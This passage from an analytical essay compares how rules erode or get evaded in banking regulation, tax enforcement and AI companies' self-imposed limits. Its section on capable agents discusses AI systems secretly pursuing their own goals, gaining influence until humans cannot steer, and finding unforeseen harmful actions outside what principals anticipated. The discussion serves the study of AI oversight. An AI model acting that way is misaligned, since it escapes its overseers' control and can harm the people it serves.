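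In 1998 Citicorp, a bank, merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a large investment bank. Existing law gave the new company, Citigroup, at least two years to sell whatever it couldn't legally keep. In November 1999 Congress repealed the ban on affiliations between banks and securities firms, by 90 votes to 8 in the Senate, and Citigroup no longer had to sell the investment bank. Most of the limits on what a deposit-taking bank could do itself stayed in place.

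If the aim was to keep the two industries apart, the rule had eroded completely by 1999. It's much less clear that depositors became less safe. Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found in a 1994 study that securities sold by banks' affiliates in the 1920s had defaulted less often than similar ones sold by independent investment banks, which weakens the original case for the law. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, which collapsed in 2008, were independent investment banks, which Glass-Steagall allowed. But Citigroup also needed a rescue, so the crisis doesn't settle the question.

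### American bank rules after 2008

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2015, when Silicon Valley Bank was a little below that threshold, its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise it. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018 and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve relaxed several requirements for those banks in 2019.

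Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and it failed in March 2023. The next month, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors who had been slow to see the problems and to make the bank fix them. It also blamed the looser rules and a change in supervisory policy after 2018. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

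One of the relaxed rules required large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that under the earlier version, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9 per cent short in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. It would have had to find more cash or explain the shortfall to its supervisors. This might not have saved it, because customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next, far more than the rule assumed. The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession. Silicon Valley Bank's first test was not due until 2024, and the scenarios used in those years assumed falling interest rates, which would have helped the bank.

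The bank had dozens of unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, argues in *Modernizing financial regulation* that supervisors had lost sight of the main financial risks and that "more findings do not equal better supervision". She and Barr agree that supervisors failed to act on the dangers that mattered. In his review, Barr attributes part of this failure to the loosening, while Bowman wants supervisors to drop minor findings and concentrate on serious ones.

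American regulators also spent years deciding how to apply the final part of Basel III, the post-crisis agreement on bank capital. Their 2023 proposal would have raised the main capital requirement by 16 per cent for the affected banking groups. Banks campaigned hard against it, including with television advertising. A revised plan in 2024 would have raised the requirement by 9 per cent for the largest groups, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. In March 2026 regulators replaced the 2023 proposal with a package that would relax requirements for the largest banks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026). Capital would likely fall modestly but stay well above its pre-crisis level, according to RegAlert's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory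 capital framework* (2026).

The News International's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026) describes how large banks pressed for further changes until the comment period closed in June. The rules were still not final at the start of December 2026, though Bowman expected to finish them shortly. Over three years, the plan had changed from a large increase in capital requirements to a small cut.

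The Federal Reserve has already changed the stress tests. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed voted 6–1 in September to invite public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years. Comments may expose errors in the models, but inviting them also gives banks a better idea of the test in advance, as the published sampling dates did for American counties. Averaging delays the full effect of a bad result.

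### Telling correction from erosion

Some of these rules were probably too strict. Bowman (2026) told Congress that many supervisory findings concerned paperwork, and that fixed thresholds catch small banks that have merely grown with the economy. She reported that banks' share of new mortgages fell from about 60 per cent in 2008 to about 35 per cent in 2023. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) likewise presents the new package as a correction.

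The case for looser mortgage rules rests on more than bank profits, because a strict rule achieves little once the activity has moved outside it. Suppose a rule prevents 80 per cent of bad loans at banks that make 35 per cent of all loans, and bad loans are equally common everywhere. The rule then prevents 28 per cent of all bad loans. A looser rule that prevents only 60 per cent at banks, but brings their share of lending back to 60 per cent, prevents 36 per cent. Looser capital rules might not bring the lending back, though, because banks also left the mortgage business after paying large legal settlements over earlier loans, and Bowman's figures don't separate the causes.

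Comparing a rule change with the reason for it can show whether the change goes further than the reason justifies. The American economy grew by a little under 40 per cent in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018. Indexing the $50 billion threshold to that growth would have raised it to about $69 billion, so growth accounts for less than a tenth of the rise to $250 billion. There were other arguments for a higher threshold. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on regulation after the crisis, suggested $100 billion for some requirements in 2014, when he was still writing tough rules for the largest banks. His suggestion is good evidence that the first threshold was too low, but it doesn't support $250 billion. The thresholds are due to move again, and *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks want them tied to economic growth. Automatic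 indexing would at least remove one recurring excuse for a much larger change.

Another test is whether revisions ever go against the regulated firms. Officials who were only correcting mistakes would find some rules too weak and tighten them. The Basel Committee did this in 2017, when it limited how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. In the United States, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, led to a plan for higher capital requirements, which regulators then dropped. Dropping the plan looks more like erosion than correction, though it covered much besides the risks that caused the bank's failure, and parts of it may have been badly designed.

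Neither check is decisive. Bank failures are rare, so loosening a rule can look like a success for a decade even if it is harmful.

### Limits that AI developers set for themselves

A company can change a limit it sets for itself, so the limit is an external constraint only to the extent that someone outside the company can enforce it. Two well-known limits of this kind at AI companies have been dropped or have lost their central promise.

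OpenAI (2019) created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its original nonprofit. It needed billions of dollars for computing but wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap individually and expected later investors to have lower caps. It also warned that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

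Press reports from 2023, collected in *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, say the caps were later loosened to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years. OpenAI had not confirmed the change when the post appeared.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the caps. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter (OpenAI, 2025) that it needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to supply its services widely. He said the capped structure had made sense when one AI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for the very capable AI it aims to build.) Investors had a direct interest in the change. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investor,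 could have cut its $30 billion commitment to $20 billion if the conversion had failed.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company in ordinary shares, then worth about $130 billion. It also has a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and worse if it does extremely well. Suppose the caps on all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. If the company produced $1 trillion in value, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps and would now receive $260 billion. If it produced $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion and would now receive $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the extra right is worth. Leaving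 that right aside, the Foundation does worse under the new terms once the total value passes about 1.35 times the sum of the caps. Its loss is largest when profits are enormous, which is the case the caps were meant for.

Outside officials had some influence. In late 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors and can replace them. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, says that OpenAI made several changes because of nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general's offices. A private lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission, failed. Taha (2026), in *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*, reports that a jury found in May 2026 that he had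 waited too long to sue.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of dangerous capability in its models to a set of safeguards. Its central commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic revised the policy several times. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under the third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

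Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation when it explained the change to Business Insider. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review of those reports, and it includes recommendations for the whole industry.

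The argument from competition has some force. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer loses influence over what happens next. But Anthropic had strong competitors in 2023 too. Since then, it had learned that governments had not made such limits compulsory. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version, argues that it should be hard "to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy for any reason. A critic replied in the post's discussion that if the promise depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so from the start, and that the old promise read as unconditional. The critic is mostly right, although the October 2024 version did say that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards.

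By the check used for the bank threshold, the change went further than its reason justified. Competition justifies an exception for cases where rivals are pressing ahead, which the 2024 version already had, but it doesn't obviously justify dropping the promise in every other case. The risk reports and outside reviews may prove more useful than a pause that Anthropic had never announced using, but they only require the company to describe a danger and don't require it to stop.

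These limits were short-lived compared with the banking rules. The ban on affiliations between commercial and investment banks stood for 54 years before the Federal Reserve began to relax it in 1987, and Congress repealed it 12 years later. OpenAI's caps lasted about six and a half years, and Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half. Banks had to win over a regulator, defeat a rival industry in court and then persuade Congress, whereas Anthropic could change its policy by itself.

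## Whether more capable agents get round rules more often

If more capable agents get round rules more often, very rich people and large companies should do so more than others, because they can hire better lawyers and accountants. But they usually also have more to gain, more kinds of income that no third party reports to the tax authority, and more auditors watching them. For instance, the German banks that gained from risk models were mostly large, partly because the models were expensive. Income tax gives the best chance of separating the effect of capability from these other differences, because it applies to almost everyone and researchers have unusually good records.

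### Hidden wealth in Scandinavia

In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman matched leaked lists of offshore customers to official wealth records for the whole populations of Norway, Sweden and Denmark. The lists came from HSBC's Swiss bank and from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up shell companies. The economists also used data from Norwegian and Swedish tax amnesties, which offered lighter treatment to people who disclosed hidden assets. According to the EU Tax Observatory's summary of the same name, the richest 0.01 per cent of households owned about half of the wealth in the HSBC and amnesty data. The economists then divided an estimate of all Scandinavian offshore wealth among households in the same proportions.

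Alstadsæter and colleagues concluded that the richest 0.01 per cent evade about 25 per cent of the tax they owe. In the 2017 version of their paper, they put the average for the whole population at about 3 per cent. Random audits had found evasion of less than 5 per cent at every level of wealth.

The scaling up is the weak step, because HSBC's customers and people who confess may not resemble everyone else who hides money. The 2017 version put the top figure close to 30 per cent. As a rough check from later American data, *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate, based on reports from foreign banks, that the top 0.01 per cent of Americans by income own about a third of the wealth Americans hold in tax havens. If the Scandinavian share were also a third instead of a half, and nearly all of this group's evasion were offshore,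 the 25 per cent would fall to about 18. That is still about six times the average, so the pattern of higher evasion at the top seems more reliable than the exact figure.

One of the 2017 results counts against the idea that capable agents always find another way. Alstadsæter and colleagues found that people who disclosed their tax evasion under an amnesty did not then avoid more tax legally, even though legal avoidance was the nearest strategy still open to them and they could afford the advice. But people who volunteer for an amnesty may be unusually willing to pay, so the result may not hold for evaders who did not come forward.

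### What American auditors missed

The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income goes unreported. Guyton and colleagues examined 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors detected unreported income equal to 4 per cent of people's true income. The detected rate was 4 to 5 per cent across most of the income distribution but only 0.6 per cent for the top 0.01 per cent.

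Random audits implied that the top 0.01 per cent evaded less than 0.05 per cent of their tax, but the IRS's other audits show that this is too low. In an average year, the IRS audited 17 per cent of the group outside the random programme, and its auditors recommended $967 million in extra tax. Even if everyone they didn't audit had evaded nothing, the group would have evaded at least 1.2 per cent of its tax.

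In particular, auditors missed foreign accounts and income from private businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. In random audits, they had checked the foreign-account reports of 98 people who later confessed to hiding money offshore, and had flagged fewer than five of them. The highest earners get about 45 per cent of their reported income through these private businesses, but auditors examining an owner rarely checked the business's books. When the IRS randomly audited 4,515 S corporations, a common type of such business, for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had left out 19.5 per cent of their true profits. Audits of individual owners had found about 5 per cent of this kind of income missing.

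Guyton and colleagues had no complete measurement of either, so they estimated the missing evasion under three sets of assumptions. The table's second column adds evasion that the IRS thinks its best auditors would have found but average ones missed.

| Unreported share of the top 1 per cent's true income | Found in audits | With the IRS's correction for weaker auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 2.3% | 12.4% |
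| Plus offshore and business evasion, low estimate | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| Plus offshore and business evasion, middle estimate | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Plus offshore and business evasion, high estimate | 14.9% | 21.8% |

Without the IRS's correction, the low estimate shows the top 1 per cent evading at about the same rate as everyone else, and the other two show them evading at a higher rate. The correction adds uncertainty because nobody knows how to divide the extra evasion between rich and poor, and different divisions change the estimate for the richest 0.1 per cent by about ten percentage points. Guyton and colleagues were more confident in the 2021 version, which put the rate at 7 per cent in the bottom half of the distribution and more than 20 per cent in the top 1 per cent.

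The main critics, the government economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter, argued that the 2021 estimates were too high. Reck, Risch and Zucman, three of the paper's five authors, published a reply that October. The dispute is part of a larger one about inequality. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, find that top incomes have grown much less than other researchers think. Their method attributes about 18 per cent of all unreported income to the top 1 per cent, while Guyton and colleagues put the share between 22 and 39 per cent. This group reports about 20 per cent of all income, so it would evade at slightly below the average rate by Auten and Splinter's estimate, and at nearly twice the average by the highest estimate from Guyton and colleagues.

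Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”*, point out that two-thirds of estimated under-reporting never appears in random audits, so estimates of who evades depend heavily on how researchers allocate it. Researchers were still arguing in August 2026, when Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, traced three-quarters of the gap between the two camps' estimates of top incomes to eight differences in method. The American evidence shows that rich people's evasion is harder to find, but not that they evade a larger share of their income.

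### Skill, stakes and opportunity

Even a clear finding that the rich evade more tax would not show that skill was the reason, because other people may report less of their income to the IRS. About 90 per cent of the income of the bottom 99 per cent comes from wages and pensions, which employers and pension funds report to the IRS and withhold tax from. The IRS estimated that people leave out 1 per cent of such income and 7 per cent of interest and dividends. The figure rises to 19 per cent for income that others report only in part, such as capital gains and profits from private businesses, and to 63 per cent for income that nobody else reports.

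These rates allow a rough estimate of how much evasion opportunity alone would produce. If the bottom 99 per cent get 90 per cent of their income from wages and pensions and 10 per cent from sources nobody else reports, they would leave out about 7 per cent of the total. The top 0.01 per cent get about two-thirds of their income from private businesses, capital gains and similar sources, and 15 per cent from interest and dividends. If the two-thirds is partly reported by others and the remainder is wages, they would leave out about 14 per cent. The richest would therefore evade at about twice the rate of the bottom 99 per cent even if both groups behaved identically with each kind of income.

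Much of this difference disappears among people with the same kind of income. Sole proprietors run a business in their own name, and auditors examine their business income thoroughly at every level. The auditors found that sole proprietors left out 37 per cent of this income overall, and that those in the top 1 per cent left out 19 per cent. For income from partnerships and S corporations, a draft paper described in TaxProf Blog's *Iselin and Reck* argues that the top 1 per cent plausibly misreport at between 0.3 and 1.0 times the rate of everyone else. So richer people seem to evade no more than others with similar opportunities, and perhaps less. But rich people partly choose their opportunities. An owner who runs a company can take money as profit instead of salary, and most of the growth in the top 1 per cent's share of income since the 1980s has come through businesses of this kind.

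The amount at stake also matters, because good concealment has a fixed cost. Guyton and colleagues extend Allingham and Sandmo's model of evasion by letting taxpayers pay a set fee to reduce the chance of detection. Suppose a shell company and a discreet lawyer cost $50,000 and cut this chance from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. With the 75 per cent fraud penalty, the average gain per dollar of tax evaded rises from 65 cents to 96.5 cents, before the fee. The fee is worth paying for anyone who evades more than about $159,000 in tax. Someone evading $10,000 would gain only $3,150 from the extra secrecy, however clever they were. In this model, rich people hide their evasion better because they are hiding more, and anyone with the same sum at stake would buy the same help.

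The IRS audits rich people more often, which can also give them a stronger reason to pay for concealment that ordinary auditors can't detect.

Capability as defined here includes resources, so evasion by the rich supports a weak version of the claim, that agents with more money can buy ways round a rule that others can't afford. The argument about AI depends on a stronger version, that greater skill helps even when the stakes and opportunities are the same. None of this tax evidence isolates skill. A good test would compare people of different ability who had the same income, auditors and advice. Comparisons between AI models come closer to that than anything in tax records.

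### Why large firms may find fraud harder

The HSBC list reached the authorities because Hervé Falciani, a computer specialist at the bank, had copied it. A large organisation has more resources for getting round a rule, but also more people who can expose it. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, based a model of tax enforcement on this weakness.

Employers report wages to the tax authority, but an employer and its workers could agree to report less and share the tax they save. This is easy in a very small firm, but a large firm needs accurate records to run its business, and many employees use them. Kleven and colleagues point out that any one of those employees can reveal the true figures, by accident or on purpose.

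The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of employees. If each employee has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing the fraud, independently of the others, a firm with 5 employees has about a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year. With 100 employees the chance is 63 per cent, and with 500 it is over 99 per cent. Under the American fraud penalty, evasion stops being profitable when the chance of detection passes 57 per cent. In this example, a firm reaches that point at 85 employees, even if the IRS never audits anyone.

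Rewards for informers strengthen the effect. A firm might evade $1,000 in tax per worker and give all of it to the workers, while the government pays informers 10 per cent of what it recovers. In a firm of 5, an informer would get $500 and lose $1,000. In a firm of 200, an informer would get $20,000 and still lose only $1,000. To prevent this, the firm would have to pay every worker more than that reward, which would cost far more than the fraud saves.

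Kleven and colleagues also put the model into a theory of economic growth. Firms in poor countries are small, so governments there can't collect much tax. As technology improves and firms grow, enforcement gets easier. The regulated firms become more capable and comply more, which is the opposite of what the premise about capable agents would suggest.

The American audits of S corporations broadly fit the model. Among owners with high but not extreme incomes, smaller corporations left out about 30 per cent of their profits, and those in the top tenth by assets left out about 15 per cent. Corporations with one or two owners left out around 25 per cent on average, and those with more owners about 12.5 per cent.

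These figures are an imperfect test because they sort firms by assets and owners, not by employees. They also count honest mistakes as evasion, and a large firm with a proper accounting department probably makes fewer. Auditing a chain of shops takes far more work than auditing one shop, so auditors may have missed more evasion at the large firms. For large firms to have evaded as much as small ones, auditors would have had to miss about 60 per cent of the evasion at the large firms and none at the small ones. That is a lot to miss, but the previous results make it hard to rule out.

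A tax scheme called micro-captive insurance is a reason to take this possibility seriously. A business owner sets up a small insurance company in a place with no income tax and pays it premiums, which the business deducts from its taxable profit. If the insurance isn't genuine, the owner has only moved money between their own companies without paying tax on it. In 2016 the IRS required users of certain micro-captive schemes to identify themselves, and 12,874 owners of S corporations did so for the tax years 2017 to 2020. The scheme's popularity among very high earners came almost entirely from owners of large corporations, the group that auditors had found most compliant.

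The whistleblower model works best against fraud that many employees can see, and less well when only a few people hold the evidence. Volkswagen was one of the world's largest employers, yet outsiders with measuring equipment exposed its software that detected emissions tests. The model is no help against an arrangement that a firm openly declares and defends as legal, as most multinationals do when they shift profits. Size therefore seems to make hidden violations harder and legal avoidance easier, and a regulator can expect large firms to move from violations to avoidance.

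### Whether smarter agents cost more to employ

Economists have a large theoretical literature on agents who know more than the people they work for, and Robin Hanson thinks it counts against the fear of capable AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he responds to Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, gain influence and gradually leave humans unable to steer society. Hanson treats this as a claim about agency rents, the extra income an agent can get because its employer can't see everything it knows and does.

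Hanson lists conditions that make these relationships harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are difficult to replace and agents who can coordinate with one another. But he writes that the literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. Hanson expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an employer gets $90 out of a possible $100 from one agent, an agent who can produce $200 might deliver $180. The employer would lose $20 instead of $10 but receive $90 more.

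He also asks whether a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable advisers. He suspects not, and thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to argue for that claim.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), after consulting economists who work on contracts. They found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. In most models, the two are equally rational or the employer is more capable. Economists have hardly studied large gaps in intelligence, so their work hasn't shown that such gaps are harmless.

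An even more important limit is that the employer in these models almost always knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett said it would be easy to write a model without this assumption. An employer who pays for lower carbon dioxide levels, having thought of only one way to achieve them, could end up rewarding a chemical reaction that kills everyone. This conclusion follows so directly from the employer's ignorance that economists have seen little point in publishing it. Hanson replied that real employers often don't know what their agents can do, so economists would have had plenty of reason to model this if it explained many actual failures.

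Carlier and Davidson are right about what the models can show. A perfectly rational agent in these models always picks its best option from a list of actions that its employer already knows. The agents in Russell's loophole principle are dangerous because they find actions that aren't on the list. So Hanson's perfectly rational agents are evidence only about skill in choosing among known actions, not about skill in discovering new ones.

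The models also usually assume that a court can enforce the contract, which may not be true for an AI that humans can't punish. Small changes in the set-up change their results a great deal, so they don't establish a general rule about intelligence. An employer could reduce rents by making many similar AI systems compete, and rents would also fall because copying an AI is easier than training another worker. More complex tasks would raise rents because they are harder to monitor.

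Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents, because ordinary rents could make AI systems rich over time. Humans could then lose influence even while growing richer. The principal-agent models measure what an agent takes while doing its job, but not what it does with the money afterwards.

AI researchers still use the principal-agent framework. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies it alongside agency law, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses it to analyse AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. The framework is a sensible way to describe the problem, but it does not show whether the losses grow faster than the agent's usefulness.

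### When both sides grow stronger

When agents become more capable, those who constrain them usually do too. Regulators can buy better computers, and developers can use AI to look for holes in their own defences. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more.

Their simplest example is software with a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average it has A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and both sides find the same number, the attacker's average rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls as they find more.

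| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |

At first the two sides seldom find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. Later the defender has found so many flaws that the attacker finds few that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for armies defending a border, where a small force leaves gaps that a large one can fill. They also show that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which is more likely when they use similar tools.

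The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every route and an attack fails wherever the defence is complete. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the first condition. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a missile and both sides fire equal numbers, on average 2 out of 10 missiles get through, or 200 out of 1,000, so more investment on both sides means more hits.

A regulator who fixes the wording of a rule closes that gap for everyone, as a software patch does. Having to catch each evader separately is closer to missile defence, where more attempts mean more escapes even if the share that succeed stays the same. A constant share may be tolerable for tax evasion, but not for a harm that must never happen. Even in the patching model, the number of usable flaws falls to one only when both sides have found 99 out of 100.

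The model also assumes that repairs create no new flaws and that the defender keeps up. If the attacker goes from finding 25 flaws to 75 while the defender stays at 25, the number the attacker can use rises from 19 to 56. American tax enforcement has looked more like the second case than a balanced contest. Guyton and colleagues report that the audit rate for partnerships and S corporations fell by more than 80 per cent between 2011 and 2019, to about 0.05 per cent. They also cite an estimate that auditing complex partnerships brings in $20 for every dollar spent, compared with $10 for simple ones.

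## Tax and audit rules backed by independent reports

Tax authorities audit few people but still collect most of the tax they are owed. The IRS projected that taxpayers paid about 85 per cent of their 2022 taxes voluntarily and on time. Most of them faced an audit rate well below 1 per cent, so fear of an ordinary audit can't explain why they paid.

Third-party reporting explains much of it, because a computer can check tax returns against what employers and banks report. An employer deducts wages from its taxable profit, so it has little reason to help a worker cheat. If it reported $50,000 of pay as $40,000, the worker would owe less tax but the employer would owe tax on another $10,000 of profit.

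### The Danish audit experiment

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) uses an experiment by the Danish tax authority to examine whether people pay tax on their wages because they are honest or because they can't hide the money. The authority took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen employees and benefit recipients in both halves, telling some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that the chance was one in two.

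Auditors found that people had left out about 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties also reported, and about 40 per cent of the income that no one else reported. Third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2 per cent. If third parties had reported half of all income and the two evasion rates had stayed the same, overall evasion would have been about 20 per cent.

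The low overall evasion rate is therefore poor evidence that Danes are unusually honest. Many people had both income that someone else reported and income that nobody else reported, and a person who disliked cheating would have reported both in full. The true gap in evasion between the two is probably even larger than the audits found, because even a thorough audit can miss a cash payment that leaves no record. Still, people reported more than half of the income that nobody else had reported.

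The letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more of their self-reported income. Neither affected income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing to correct. The letter that promised an audit had a larger effect than the one that gave a 50% chance of an audit, so the letters didn't work merely by reminding people to check their returns.

### Detection that depends on the kind of income

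These results fit the evasion condition if the probability of detection depends on which income a taxpayer hides. Suppose a woman earns $60,000 in wages and $5,000 in cash from private lessons. The tax authority has a 5 per cent chance of noticing if she leaves out the lesson income and a 99 per cent chance if she leaves out her wages. With the American fraud penalty of 75 per cent, she gains an average of 91 cents for each dollar of tax she evades on the lessons and loses an average of 73 cents for each dollar she evades on her wages. Even if she cared only about money, she would report her wages, which are 92 per cent of her income.

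The latest American figures show the same pattern. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, reports that people declare wages with 99 per cent accuracy but misreport about 55 per cent of income with little or no third-party reporting. The IRS's estimates for the two income groups in between come from its audits for 2014 to 2016.

| What the IRS learns from others | Examples | Share misreported |
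|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything, and the payer withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| Nearly everything, without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Part of it | Capital gains, partnership profits | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Sole proprietors' income, farm income, rents | 55% |

The last three rates are somewhat lower than the older ones used earlier to compare rich and poor taxpayers, but they rank in the same order. The drop from 6 per cent to 1 per cent suggests that withholding helps too, though wages also differ from interest and pensions in other ways. When an employer has already sent the tax to the government, a worker who wants to evade it has to claim it back.

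The formula is less accurate for the bottom row. With so little chance of detection, purely selfish people should hide all of this income, but people report almost half of it, perhaps because they have an exaggerated fear of detection and dislike cheating, the reasons Sandmo gave.

The United States has withheld tax from wages since 1943, so people have had decades to look for ways round it. One way is to stop income from counting as wages, for instance by treating an employee as an independent contractor, whom the IRS taxes as a sole proprietor. Withholding still works for wages, but it then covers less of what people earn. If $50,000 of pay moves from the first row of the table to the last, the expected misreporting at these average rates rises from $500 to $27,500.

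Congress can also narrow the reporting rules. In 2021 it required payment platforms to report anyone who received more than $600 a year for goods and services. The IRS repeatedly delayed the change, and in 2025 Congress restored the old threshold of $20,000 and more than 200 transactions. This saved many casual sellers confusing paperwork but left the IRS with less information about small businesses.

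It's hard to tell whether American compliance has changed recently. The IRS calls the 85 per cent figure consistent with recent levels, but it based the projection mainly on the behaviour found in the 2014 to 2016 audits, so some of the stability comes from the method. Johnson points out that the IRS then delayed the update due in autumn 2025, which would have helped to show the effects of recent changes in tax law and staffing.

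### Ecuador's firms raise their costs

A wage is fairly easy to check because the employer reports the same number that the government taxes. A firm pays tax on its profit, which is revenue minus costs, and third parties may report much of the revenue but only some of the costs.

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies the first large-scale use of such reports by Ecuador's tax authority. Businesses had to name their suppliers to deduct purchases, so the authority could estimate a firm's sales from its customers' tax returns. It added card payments, exports and bank interest. In 24 per cent of company tax returns, the firm had declared less revenue than these sources showed. The true share was probably higher, because cash sales to consumers seldom appeared in the reports.

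In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct old returns. Only 11 to 19 per cent of firms did so, depending on the round. Some notices never arrived, but most firms simply didn't respond. The authority could legally prosecute a firm for ignoring the request only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it couldn't afford to do for thousands of firms. Firms with large discrepancies were about as likely to respond as firms with small ones.

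The firms that did raise their declared revenue followed the notice closely. When it gave the amount that third parties had reported, they added an average of 93 cents per dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of all amending firms matched the stated total exactly. In the first round, when the notice mentioned only that there was a discrepancy, they added 36 cents per dollar, even though the authority already had evidence of the rest.

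The firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. The sample notice in the paper is for a firm that declared revenue of $190,500 when third parties had reported $255,300. A firm that made the average adjustments would add about $60,100 of revenue and $57,700 of costs, so its taxable profit would rise by $2,400. Firms in Ecuador shared 15 per cent of their profit with employees and paid 25 per cent tax on the rest, so the government would collect about $510 in extra tax. If the whole discrepancy were profit, the government would collect about $13,800.

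Some of the added costs may have been real. Auditors looked for firms with suspiciously low profit relative to their revenue, which gave firms a reason to hide both sales and costs. About a quarter of returns declared lower costs than third parties had reported. But honest corrections don't explain the whole pattern. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and the extra costs most often appeared under "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to check. To separate real costs from invented ones, the authority would have needed a full audit, which third-party reporting was meant to avoid.

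Ecuador's results show two weaknesses. Most firms ignored the evidence because the authority couldn't easily punish them, a problem of money and law that a richer government could largely fix. Most of the firms that did respond moved the adjustment to a line of the tax return that the authority couldn't verify. That problem would remain in any country that taxes profit, although reports on more kinds of cost would reduce it.

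### Bank accounts in other countries

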